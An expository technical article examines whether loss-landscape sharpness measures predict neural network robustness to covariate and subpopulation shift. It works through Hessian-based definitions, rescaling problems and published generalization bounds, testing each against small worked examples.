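# Loss curvature as a predictor of robustness to distribution shift, and why it differs between subpopulations

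## What loss curvature is and what counts as distribution shift

A neural network turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the training examples. Loss curvature is how fast the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. When training ends, small changes to the weights barely raise the loss in some networks but raise it steeply in others. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in the 1990s that a flat minimum, a low-loss solution with little curvature around it, should do better on examples outside the training set. Researchers have disputed the idea ever since.

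Much current interest is in examples that differ in kind from the training data. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic network trained elsewhere. Can its engineers use a quantity computed at the trained weights to predict how much accuracy will drop on the hospital's own patients, and for which groups it will drop most? Other forecasting methods exist, but they are unreliable for some groups. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods that predict accuracy on shifted data, found that current methods fail on datasets whose groups come from a strong spurious correlation, meaning a link between the label and an irrelevant attribute that holds in the training data but breaks later. The methods did not show this failure on groups without such a correlation.

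Loss curvature describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights when the data are fixed. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, so the data change while the weights stay the same. Using curvature to predict robustness to distribution shift therefore requires a further argument connecting the two. Curvature is directly relevant to practical changes that alter the weights, such as pruning, which deletes some of them to make a network smaller, or training on different hardware, which produces slightly different values. But evidence from those cases does not settle what happens on new data.

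### The loss near a trained solution

Write $w$ for all the weights as one long vector and $L(w)$ for the average loss over the training examples. The gradient $g$ is the vector of first derivatives of $L$, one slope per weight. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, and its entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the rate at which the slope along weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ moves. If the weights move by a small amount $\delta$, the second-order Taylor expansion approximates the new loss:

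$$L(w+\delta) \approx L(w) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta .$$

The first term is the loss where training stopped. The second is the change that the slope alone would produce, which is zero at a minimum because the gradient is zero there. The third is the curvature term, which grows with the square of the step, so doubling $\delta$ quadruples the rise. The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and the curvature along each one is its eigenvalue.

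In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested how long a quadratic approximation of the loss stays accurate during training. They trained a language model with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens (word fragments), saved it at every tenth of the run, and continued from each saved point using the approximation in place of the true loss. From the 90 percent mark, the approximation predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10 percent for between 8.4 and 10 percent of the whole run, where 10 was the most the test allowed. From the halfway mark, it stayed that accurate for at most 1.9 percent of the run. Second-order reasoning is therefore safer near the end of training than in the middle, at least for the kind of parameter changes an optimizer makes. A shift in the data need not correspond to a parameter change of that kind or size.

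Meterez and colleagues' stand-in keeps only one of the Hessian's two parts, the Gauss–Newton part. This part comes from how strongly the network's outputs respond to the weights, and it is never negative in any direction. The other part comes from how the outputs curve as the weights change, multiplied by how much the loss would still change if the outputs changed. It is zero when the loss is squared error and the network fits every training example exactly. Miyagawa (2026) builds on this fact in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*. In such a network, the summed curvature equals the average squared length of the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, so high curvature means that outputs on the training examples are sensitive to the weights.

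The Hessian does not always exist. *On the geometry of flat minima* (Josz, 2025) gives an example of a tiny network with a rectifier (a unit that passes positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero) whose loss has no second derivative at some minima. It also gives a loss with a line of minima that all have the same top Hessian eigenvalue, 2, even though the fourth-order terms make one of them flatter than the rest.

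### Measures of sharpness and how to compute them

Sharpness is any single number that summarises the curvature near a solution, but researchers don't agree on which number to use. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) notes in its glossary that definitions of sharpness vary between works, and Josz makes the same point about flatness. Four measures are the most common.

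The top eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the steepest direction. The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, so it is proportional to the average curvature over directions. *On the Curvature of the Loss Landscape* (Pouplin, Roy and colleagues, 2023) points out that the trace can be misleading at a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel there, giving a trace of zero even though the region is not flat.

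The two remaining measures track how much the loss rises when the weights change. Average-case sharpness is the expected rise when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\rho$ is added to every weight. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise within distance $\rho$ of the solution. At a minimum, for small $\rho$, these are approximately $\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H)$ and $\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\lambda_{\max}$, so they are rescaled versions of the trace and the top eigenvalue. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) derive a more general version in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* and warn that, away from a minimum, the slope dominates and worst-case sharpness is roughly $\rho$ times the length of the gradient. Worst-case sharpness is therefore partly a measure of slope for a network whose training stopped early.

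All four measures depend on which examples go into the loss. Pouplin and colleagues note that the Hessian over a full dataset is the mean of the Hessians over its equal-sized batches. Similarly, it is the mean of the Hessians over groups, weighted by group size. A group that makes up 1 percent of the data gets 1 percent of the weight, so its curvature could be several times the average and barely affect the overall curvature. Later work therefore computes a Hessian for each group separately.

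The Hessian of a large network is too big to write out, since a network with 25 million weights has a Hessian with more than 600 trillion entries. Curvature can still be measured because software can compute the Hessian-vector product $Hv$ for any chosen vector $v$ without forming $H$. It takes the gradient, multiplies it by $v$ to get a single number, and differentiates that number. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, a software package for this purpose, report that this takes as much computation as one ordinary backpropagation, the backward pass that computes a gradient. Curvature measurements are then computed from repeated products.

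- For the top eigenvalue, power iteration multiplies a random vector by $H$ again and again until it lines up with the steepest direction. Lanczos iteration makes better use of the same products. It keeps the successive vectors perpendicular to one another and assembles from them a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate those of $H$. The estimates at the two ends of the spectrum settle first, as *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) explains, so a moderate number of steps is enough for $\lambda_{\max}$ even with hundreds of millions of weights.
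- For the trace, Hutchinson's method draws vectors $v$ of random signs and averages $v^\top H v$.
- For average-case sharpness, one adds noise to the weights, records the loss, and repeats.
- Worst-case sharpness needs a search. Gradient ascent in weight space climbs the loss and pulls the weights back whenever they leave the permitted radius. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that about 20 steps usually suffice with a method that sets its own step size.

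In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) call direct measurement of the top eigenvalue impractical for large language models, because the iteration can take hundreds of Hessian-vector products and fast attention code often lacks the second derivatives. They propose a substitute called critical sharpness. On a quadratic with curvature $\lambda$, gradient descent increases the loss once the learning rate (the step size) exceeds $2/\lambda$. They therefore take the optimizer's next step, find the smallest learning rate $\eta_c$ at which that step would raise the loss, and report $2/\eta_c$. The search doubles or halves the rate until it brackets $\eta_c$ and then bisects. It needs five or six forward passes and no derivatives beyond those already used to compute the update. They applied it to the published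 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 and found that critical sharpness fell early and then rose through the rest of training.

However, critical sharpness measures curvature along only one direction. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, it is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, with most weight on the directions in which the gradient is large, and it cannot exceed $\lambda_{\max}$. Measuring the Hessian's spectrum is also feasible for large models, so "prohibitive" is too strong. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) ran Lanczos iteration on language models with up to 100 billion parameters. They estimated each Hessian-vector product by shifting the weights slightly forwards and backwards along $v$ and taking the difference of the two gradients, which requires two gradient passes and no second derivatives.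 They also tested a popular shortcut that ignores curvature between different blocks of weights, and found errors as large as the quantity being estimated.

The same threshold of $2/\lambda$ makes the top eigenvalue harder to interpret. Training with a fixed learning rate $\eta$ tends to raise $\lambda_{\max}$ until it hovers near $2/\eta$, a regime known as the edge of stability. Two networks can then differ in sharpness largely because they were trained with different learning rates.

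### The rescaling problem

A more basic objection concerns networks that compute exactly the same function. Take two weights, $u$ and $v$, an input fixed at 1, an output $uv$ and a target of 1. The loss is $(uv-1)^2$, which Josz calls the simplest neural network. Its Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2v^2 & 4uv-2 \\ 4uv-2 & 2u^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every point on the curve $uv=1$ is a minimum with zero loss. At these points, the Hessian's off-diagonal entries equal 2, and its eigenvalues are 0 and $2(u^2+v^2)$. The top eigenvalue is 4 at $u=v=1$ and about 200 at $u=10$, $v=0.1$.

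| Weights $(u, v)$ | Output $uv$ | Top eigenvalue | Largest loss rise within distance 0.1 | Adaptive top eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 4 | 0.02 | 4 |
| (3, 1/3) | 1 | 18.2 | 0.09 | 4 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | 200 | 1.0 | 4 |

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that rectifier networks in general have this freedom. Multiplying the weights of one layer by a positive number and dividing those of the next by the same number changes the Hessian but not the output for any input. For any minimum where the Hessian is not zero, there is another with the same outputs and an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue. The two networks make identical predictions on every input, shifted or not, so they have identical out-of-distribution (OOD) error, the error on data from a shifted distribution. The top eigenvalue therefore cannot by itself determine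 OOD error. This may be less of a problem among networks trained with the same recipe, since gradient descent can settle stably at (10, 0.1) only with a learning rate below 0.01, and ordinary training does not move freely along the curve.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, proposed the usual repair, adaptive sharpness. It measures each weight's perturbation relative to the size of that weight, so a weight of 10 may move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. In the example, let $u$ change by a fraction $a$ and $v$ by a fraction $b$. The loss becomes

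$$\big(uv(1+a)(1+b)-1\big)^2 = \big((1+a)(1+b)-1\big)^2 ,$$

and $u$ and $v$ have dropped out. Adaptive sharpness must therefore agree at all the minima, whatever the radius. In terms of the Hessian, one multiplies each entry by the sizes of its two weights. The result is a matrix of four 2s at every point on the curve, and its top eigenvalue is 4.

Kwon and colleagues compared networks that differed in batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout. The rank correlation between sharpness and the gap between training and test loss rose from 0.17 to 0.64 when they switched to adaptive sharpness. The test data was of the same kind as the training data, so adaptive sharpness may still fail to rank models by their error on shifted data.

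Adaptive sharpness is still sensitive to the scale of a classifier's raw scores, called logits. Classifiers use these scores to compute the probability of each label, and they usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct label. Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its logits by 10 changes none of its decisions but pushes both the loss and adaptive sharpness towards zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore report results with and without a normalisation that divides each example's logits by their spread.

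A second fix removes the redundant directions before measuring curvature. In the example, the eigenvalue of 0 belongs to the direction along the curve $uv=1$, where the loss stays flat only because the two weights compensate for each other. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) calls this "false flatness", as opposed to intrinsic flatness, where the function changes but the loss barely does. Miyagawa defines flatness on a space where each family of equivalent weights is a single point. This is cleaner than rescaling weight by weight, but most robustness experiments use plain or adaptive sharpness.

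### Curvature in the weights and curvature in the input

Input curvature is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. It describes how the loss responds to changes in the input, such as changes to the pixels of an image. If the input in the example is $x$ instead of 1, the loss is $(uvx-1)^2$ and its second derivative in $x$ is $2(uv)^2$, which equals 2 at every minimum in the table. Input curvature depends only on the function the network computes, so rescaling does not change it. Partly for that reason, Poschl (2025) proposes a measure of input-space sharpness in *The Curvature Rate λ*.

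The example also shows how the two might be connected. Raising the input by 10 percent changes the output to $1.1uv$, exactly as if $u$ had grown by 10 percent. The loss rises from 0 to 0.01 at all three points. The equivalent change in $u$ has length 0.1 at (1, 1) and length 1 at (10, 0.1), where the loss is nearly flat in that direction. A weight change that is equivalent to a change in the data should therefore be measured relative to the size of the weight.

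Something similar holds in larger networks, because the first layer multiplies the input by its weights. Miyagawa proves that, for squared error and a network that fits its training data exactly, low weight curvature limits the average squared gradient of the output with respect to the input. The limit also depends on the size of the first layer's weights, the size of the smallest training input, and a constant that relates the output's gradients with respect to the weights and the input. This result limits only the first derivative at the training inputs, which is weaker than limiting input curvature, and high weight curvature does not imply that the input gradient is large.

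The link to input curvature itself needs more assumptions. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, show that a larger learning rate, which favours flatter solutions, also lowers the expected top eigenvalue of the input Hessian. They assume that training is stable and close to convergence, that the loss is smooth, and that a certain ratio, summed over layers, does not fall as the learning rate grows. That ratio compares the size of each layer's incoming signal with the size of its weights and with the signal's sensitivity to the input. Flatness alone does not guarantee that the summed ratio won't fall. Both results also concern small changes around given inputs, and photographs from another country differ from the old photographs by more than that.

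### Kinds of distribution shift

In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes while the correct label for any given input stays the same. For example, a network might be trained on X-rays from one hospital's scanner and used on darker images from another's. With DomainBed, a standard collection of test sets for this kind of problem, researchers train a model on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and test it on one not used in training, such as sketches. Several similar test sets exist for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of the same categories, ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that its makers picked because an existing classifier got them wrong.

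Corruption is a covariate shift in which a known process degrades the input without changing its meaning, as when rain blurs the image from a car's camera. ImageNet-C applies noise, blur, simulated weather and digital damage to ImageNet's validation images at increasing levels of severity. Of the three kinds of shift, mild corruption is closest to the small input changes that input curvature describes.

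In subpopulation shift, groups' shares of the data change, but the distribution of examples within each group stays the same. A group is a set of examples that share a demographic attribute, a class, or a combination of label and attribute. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) writes the training distribution as a mixture $\sum_g \alpha_g P_g$, where $P_g$ is the distribution within group $g$ and $\alpha_g$ is the group's share. The new distribution is $\sum_g \beta_g P_g$, where $\beta_g$ is the group's new share.

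CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, is the standard example. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports that the data are 44 percent non-blond women, 14 percent blond women, 41 percent non-blond men and 1 percent blond men. A network can do well on average by treating male faces as evidence against blond hair. Suppose it is right on 95 percent of each of the first three groups and on half of the blond men. Its average accuracy is 94.6 percent. If blond men became a quarter of the data, the average would fall to 83.8 percent, even though the network's weights and the types of image had not changed. Waterbirds, another common test set with a spurious correlation, combines pictures of birds with land or water backgrounds. Yang and colleagues count 3,498 of its 4,795 training images in the largest group and 56 in the smallest.

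Since nobody knows the new group shares in advance, the usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Accuracy on a mixture of groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it is lowest when the mixture contains only the worst group. A guarantee for that group therefore covers every possible set of shares. It does not cover a group with no training examples, a case that Yang and colleagues include in their scheme as attribute generalization.

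When only the groups' shares of the data change, the new loss at any setting of the weights is the sum of the old group losses, each multiplied by that group's new share. The new Hessian is the same sum taken over the old group Hessians. Both can be computed from the training data if each group has enough examples to measure. Covariate shift and corruption introduce examples whose losses can't be measured on the training data, so a prediction made from the trained weights has to assume something about how far the new examples lie from the old ones.

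## Bounds that link sharpness to error on shifted data

A bound is an upper limit on a model's loss or error on new data, written as a sum of other quantities. Several research groups have proved bounds in which one of those quantities is the sharpness at the trained weights. These bounds are the main theoretical reason to expect flat minima to be more robust to distribution shift. Since sharpness measures how the loss responds to changes in the weights, while distribution shift changes the data, a proof has to convert one kind of change into the other or add a separate term for the shift.

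### Rewriting a change in the data as a change in the weights

A linear layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If the input moves by $\Delta x$, the output becomes $Wx + W\Delta x$. If the weights move by $\Delta W$, it becomes $Wx + \Delta W x$. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) uses this resemblance to explain, informally, why training for flatness might also protect a network against small harmful changes to its inputs. The two outputs are equal whenever $\Delta W x = W\Delta x$, and for a single nonzero input there is always a solution:

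$$\Delta W = \frac{W\Delta x\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}.$$

A shift changes many inputs at once, and this formula gives a separate $\Delta W$ for each. Suppose a layer has a single weight, equal to 1, and two inputs, 1 and 2. If both inputs grow by 10 percent, raising the weight to 1.1 reproduces both new outputs. If the first grows by 10 percent and the second shrinks by 10 percent, no single weight reproduces both new outputs, because the first requires a weight of 1.1 and the second requires 0.9.

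Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020) point out in *Relative Flatness and Generalization* that a single weight change can reproduce the shift when the same linear map applies to every input. If every $x$ becomes $x + Ax$ for one fixed matrix $A$, then $W(x+Ax) = (W+WA)x$, and the weight change is $WA$. For example, if every pixel in a set of X-rays loses a fifth of its brightness, the weight change is $-0.2W$. Sensor noise doesn't fit this pattern because it differs from one image to the next.

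Petzka and colleagues apply the identity to any layer of a network, treating the features that the earlier layers compute as its input. They then average over random rotations $A$, scaled down by a small factor $t$. For a layer with one output and $m$ input features, the weight change has length $t\|w\|$ and points in a random direction, so the average rise in loss is about

$$\frac{t^2}{2m}\,\|w\|^2\operatorname{tr}(H).$$

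The product of squared weight norm and Hessian trace comes from this work, where it is called relative flatness, although a lower value means a flatter solution. It also stays the same when the weights are rescaled without changing the network's output. In the two-weight network with output $uv$, the product for the weight $u$ is $u^2\cdot 2v^2$, which equals 2 at every minimum.

Their result requires that small changes in the features do not change the correct label. In a synthetic test, they varied the distance between two classes and drew 100 datasets of 500 examples at each distance. Relative flatness stopped correlating with the gap between training and test error when the classes were so close that small changes altered the label. The result also requires that the data the model will face lie in small clusters around the training examples, and a large shift breaks this condition.

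Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, drop the restriction to linear maps. For any small input change at any training example, they derive a weight change that produces the same output. They bound its length using the ratio of the network's greatest sensitivity to its input to its least sensitivity to its weights. They conclude that low loss throughout a ball of weights guarantees low loss under small input changes. But the matching weight change can differ from example to example, so the conclusion requires each example's loss to stay low throughout the ball. Researchers usually compute worst-case sharpness on the average loss instead, by finding the single weight change that raises that average most.

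The difference between shared and separate steps matters most at a minimum, where the gradients of the individual examples cancel. A small shared step then raises some losses and lowers others, while separate steps could raise them all. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* (2021) makes the same point about training, where one weight change per batch is a weaker test than one per example. A network can therefore have low worst-case sharpness and still be fragile when a shift pushes each example in its own worst direction.

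Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, require only a looser equivalence, in which the average loss has to match. They use optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another, to write any shift as a random change to the training examples and their labels. They then look for one weight change $\delta$ that raises the average loss on the old data by the same amount, $b$, as the shift does. To first order, this means solving $g^\top\delta = b$, where $g$ is the gradient of the average loss. This is one equation with millions of unknowns, and it has a solution as long as $g$ is not zero.

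Jiang and colleagues remark that models that are not well trained easily meet this condition. At a minimum of the loss, however, $g$ is zero, so the argument fails where sharpness is of most interest. For shifts that raise the loss, keeping the curvature term repairs the argument, because a step of length $\sqrt{2b/\lambda_{\max}}$ in the direction of greatest curvature then gives the right average loss. But calculating that length requires already knowing $b$, the increase in loss caused by the shift, which is the quantity to be predicted.

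A weight change can match a shift's effect on the average loss without matching its effect on each group. Suppose a shift raises the loss by 0.4 for half the data and lowers it by 0.2 for the rest. The average rises by 0.1, just as it would under a weight change that raised the loss by 0.1 on every example. Jiang and colleagues address this by giving each demographic group its own weight change. They aim for demographic parity, meaning that the average prediction is the same for both groups. The gap between the groups on new data is at most the old gap plus the amounts by which the two groups' average predictions move. They replace each unknown amount with the largest movement that a weight change of length $\rho$ could cause, and penalise the total during training.

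For small $\rho$, this penalty is $\rho$ times the length of a gradient for each group. It limits how steeply the average prediction changes with the weights and does not involve the Hessian. $\rho$ also has no established link to the size of a real shift. The method's fairness advantage shrank as Jiang and colleagues strengthened their synthetic shift, and they attributed this to the first-order approximation.

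### Dividing the data into cells

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, avoid having to find a matching weight change at all. They divide the space of possible examples into $K$ non-overlapping cells. A model's robustness constant, $\epsilon$, is the largest difference in loss between a training example and any other point in the same cell. With probability at least $1-p$ over the choice of $n$ training examples, they prove that

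$$L_{\text{new}} \le L_{\text{train}} + M d + 2\epsilon + 3M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(2/p)}{n}} .$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the expected loss on the shifted distribution, $L_{\text{train}}$ is the average training loss, and $M$ is the largest possible loss on one example.

The term $Md$ accounts for changes in how the data is divided among the cells. Here $d$ is the sum, over all cells, of the absolute difference between a cell's share of the training data and its share of a sample of new data. If the shares do not change, $d$ is zero, however far the examples have moved within their cells. The term can be much larger than the actual increase in error. In the earlier CelebA example, where blond men became a quarter of the data, the error rate rose by 10.8 percentage points. With the four groups as cells, $d$ is 0.48. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the bound allows 48 percentage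 points of extra error for this change alone.

The term $2\epsilon$ accounts for differences within cells. One $\epsilon$ bounds the difference between old and new examples that share a cell, and the other bounds the ordinary difference between the training examples and fresh examples from the old distribution.

The square-root term accounts for sampling error and grows with the number of cells, $K$. Zou and colleagues used 1,000 cells and 500 training examples in one synthetic experiment. With those numbers, $M=1$ and $p=0.05$, the term is about 5, although the loss itself can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 1.25 million examples. Using fewer cells would also reduce it, but larger cells contain more varied examples, which raises $\epsilon$. Keeping cells small requires a lot of them, since halving each of only 20 dimensions produces more than a million. The bound's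 advantage over older ones is that $K$ does not depend on the number of weights, so the bound does not get worse as the network grows.

So far the bound does not mention sharpness. Zou and colleagues bring it in because $\epsilon$ depends on examples that nobody has seen yet, and they want to replace it with something computable from the training set. They use the measure from Petzka and colleagues in its simple form, $\kappa = \|w\|^2\operatorname{tr}(H)$. Their theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of rectifier units whose weights are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the output weights $w$. For $d_x$ input dimensions and $m$ hidden units, the result is

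$$\epsilon \le \frac{r^2}{2}\left(\left[n' + O\!\left(\frac{d_x}{m}\right)\right]\kappa + \frac{4cr}{3}\right).$$

The constant $r$ bounds the distance between the worst training example in a cell and the nearest lowest-loss point in that cell. The theorem's smoothness condition uses the constant $c$ to bound how fast the input Hessian changes inside a cell. The multiplier $n'$ relates the most sensitive example to the training average.

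The proof uses the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. Within a cell, the loss at the worst training example exceeds the minimum loss by at most about half this curvature times the squared distance between the two points, plus a correction for how much the curvature changes between them. In this network, the input Hessian and the weight Hessian both depend on which hidden units are active and how strongly the loss curves as the output changes. The output's sensitivity to the input is also proportional to $w$. These facts let Zou and colleagues bound the input Hessian by $\|w\|^2$ times the trace of the weight Hessian.

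Several of the conditions limit what this result shows. The proof assumes that the slope of the loss is zero at the lowest point of each cell, which is true if that point is inside the cell but can fail if it is on the edge. The multiplier $n'$ can be as large as the number of training examples, so with 50,000 images the same $\kappa$ could give bounds on $\epsilon$ that differ by a factor of thousands. The inequality also holds only with a certain probability over the random hidden weights. If the squared length of the inputs is 10 times their dimension, the theorem's formula gives a probability of about 75 percent in high dimensions.

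The most important restriction is that the theorem covers only the output layer. When a model is linear in its trained weights and the loss is squared error, the Hessian does not depend on the weights, so every solution has the same curvature and $\kappa$ differs between solutions only through $\|w\|^2$. We therefore learn little from the theorem about the case that made flat minima interesting, in which a deep network can settle in regions of very different curvature. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on sharpness "is not exact" and that a theorem for general networks is still missing.

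### What the tests of the cell bound measured

Zou and colleagues first tested the idea on ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a penalty of strength $\beta$ on the squared length of its weights. They trained on 50 examples, then rotated the true weight vector step by step and measured the loss on labels generated by the rotated vector. Models with a larger penalty had lower $\kappa$, and their loss rose less. This shift changes the correct label for each input but not the distribution of inputs, so it is not a covariate shift.

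Plain curvature would have ranked these models the other way round. The Hessian of the penalised loss is the Hessian of the data term plus $\beta$ in every direction, so its trace goes up as the penalty does. $\kappa$ goes down only because the penalty shrinks the weights. And small weights help here for a reason that has nothing to do with curvature. Suppose the inputs are standard normal, the true weights have length 1, and the fitted weights are $a$ times the true ones. After a rotation by the angle $\theta$, the expected squared error is

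$$1 + a^2 - 2a\cos\theta .$$

With $a=1$, the error rises from 0 before any rotation to 4 after half a turn. With $a=0.5$, it rises from 0.25 to 2.25. The model with the smaller weights has higher error for rotations below about 41 degrees and lower error for larger ones, because predictions closer to zero have smaller errors when the rule reverses.

The classification tests are closer to practical use. On RotatedMNIST, which contains handwritten digits rotated by six different angles, Zou and colleagues trained a four-layer network on five of the angles and tested it on the sixth. They used four training methods with six random seeds each, and flatter solutions tended to be more accurate on the unseen angle. They found the same tendency on PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object), with 60 models for each unseen style, and on Camelyon17 (tissue images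 from five hospitals), with 18 models and one hospital held out.

These results support a correlation between $\kappa$ and accuracy under shift, but they don't test the theorem, because training adjusted every layer of these networks. On PACS and Camelyon17, Zou and colleagues computed sharpness from the last layer alone. For the pooled RotatedMNIST plot, they also had to align the scale of sharpness across training methods, because the methods produced features of different sizes. Someone choosing between two models trained by different methods would face the same problem.

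Another synthetic experiment tested subpopulation shift. Each example had a core feature and a spurious one, which matched the label in 90 percent of the training data and half of the test data. As Zou and colleagues enlarged the model, the worst group's error barely changed. Their bound also stayed level, while an older bound based on model complexity kept growing. This supports the use of cells, but it does not show that sharpness was related to the worst group's error.

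### Bounds with a separate term for the shift

*Flatness-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound with a separate term for the shift. It bounds the test loss, averaged over small random changes to the weights, by the sum of the training loss, a sharpness penalty, a discrepancy between the training and test data, and terms for the number of weights and examples. The penalty combines worst-case sharpness at radius $\rho$ with $\rho$ times the largest gradient norm within that radius. At a minimum, the penalty is proportional to $\lambda_{\max}$. The bound assumes covariate shift and that some setting of the weights gives the true labelling.

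The discrepancy is the largest difference, over all pairs of models that the architecture can express, between how much the two models disagree on the old data and how much they disagree on the new. It depends on the architecture and the two datasets but not on the trained weights, so training cannot change it, as Zhang and colleagues accept. If the new data had the same distribution as the old, the discrepancy would be zero and the sharpness penalty would not change. Flatness helps in this bound by improving ordinary generalization, and it does not reduce the error that the bound allows for the shift. In the cell bound, by contrast, flatness limits the error from movement within a cell.

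Yoo and Yoon's final bound has the same structure. Its shift term is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions assign to the same set of examples. For photographs and sketches, that difference is essentially 1 because one can tell them apart almost perfectly. The bound then guarantees nothing about a loss that lies between 0 and 1.

### When a flatter solution does worse

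Ballas and Diou (2026), in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, derive an approximate equality instead of an upper bound. They treat each domain, such as a hospital or a style of picture, as a random draw from a larger population of domains. A model trains on $K$ of them, so $K$ now counts domains and not cells. At the weights that would be best for the whole population, the domains' gradients average to zero, but each domain still pulls in its own direction. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of these gradients and $H$ the average Hessian. Let the trained weights also carry random noise with variance $s^2$ per weight. The expected loss above the best achievable is then

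$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H^{-1}\Sigma)}{2K} + \frac{s^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H),$$

apart from smaller terms. Ballas and Diou call the left-hand part the alignment term and the right-hand part the curvature term.

The alignment term arises because the model is trained on only some of the domains. The average gradient over $K$ domains, $\hat g$, is not exactly zero at the weights that minimize the population loss, and its covariance is $\Sigma/K$. Training drives this gradient to zero by moving the weights by about $-H^{-1}\hat g$, so even a small gradient moves them a long way in a flat direction. This raises the loss by $\tfrac12 \hat g^\top H^{-1}\hat g$, and the average of this increase is the alignment term. The curvature term is the average-case sharpness described earlier.

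Flatness therefore lowers one term and can raise the other. The table gives the expected excess loss at several curvatures for a model with two weights and four training domains, with $s^2=0.01$ and a gradient variance of 1 along the first weight and 0 along the second.

| Curvature along the two weights | Alignment term | Curvature term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.001 | 1.25 |
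| 3.5 and 3.5 | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.013 | 0.100 | 0.11 |
| 5 and 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.05 |

The flattest solution is by far the worst. When both curvatures are equal, the best value is about 3.5. With 100 training domains instead of four, it would fall to about 0.7, because the average pull of many domains is closer to zero. The last row, with high curvature where the domains disagree and low curvature where they agree, is better still. Its alignment and curvature terms are both smaller than those in the second row, so Ballas and Diou's remark that reshaping the Hessian to reduce one term strictly inflates the other is too strong. The remark holds when the curvature changes by the same factor in every direction.

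Ballas and Diou also prove that neither term limits the other. Their counterexample gives domain $e$ the loss $\tfrac12 w^\top A w + b_e^\top w$, where the vectors $b_e$ average to zero. The Hessian $H$ is $A$ and the gradient covariance $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the $b_e$, so the two can be chosen independently. With two weights, a curvature of 0.05 in both directions and a variance of 1 in one of them, the trace of $H$ is 0.1 but $\operatorname{tr}(H^{-1}\Sigma)$ is 20. With a curvature of 5 and a variance of 0.1, the trace is 10 but $\operatorname{tr}(H^{-1}\Sigma)$ is 0.02. An engineer therefore cannot infer from sharpness alone how much the gradients differ between domains. Ballas and Diou built a training method, SAGE, to address both terms, and report that it set a new best result on DomainBed.

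In this formula, flatness helps only because there is noise in the weights. If $s^2$ is zero, the curvature term vanishes, and for a given $\Sigma$ more curvature is always better, because more curvature reduces the part of the error that comes from differences between domains. This seriously weakens the simple claim that flat minima resist distribution shift.

However, the formula requires $H$ to have positive curvature in every direction, which excludes even the network with output $uv$, since its Hessian has an eigenvalue of 0 at every minimum. The curvature term also depends on the units of the weights unless the noise is rescaled with them, although the alignment term does not, because $H$ and $\Sigma$ change together. The formula also assumes that the new domains come from the same population as the training domains, and it gives an average over the new domains, with no guarantee for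 the worst domain or the worst group.

### What an upper bound can say about ranking models

Suppose a bound guarantees that error on shifted data is at most 60 percent for model A and 90 percent for model B. The true errors could still be 50 percent for A and 20 percent for B, in which case choosing A for its smaller bound would mean choosing the worse model. Ranking models by their bounds also requires knowing that the gap between bound and error is similar for all of them, and none of the upper bounds above establishes that. A small bound is still useful for judging a single model. If it guarantees an error below 5 percent, the model is safe to use regardless of how other models perform. However, the bounds above are rarely that small for large networks.

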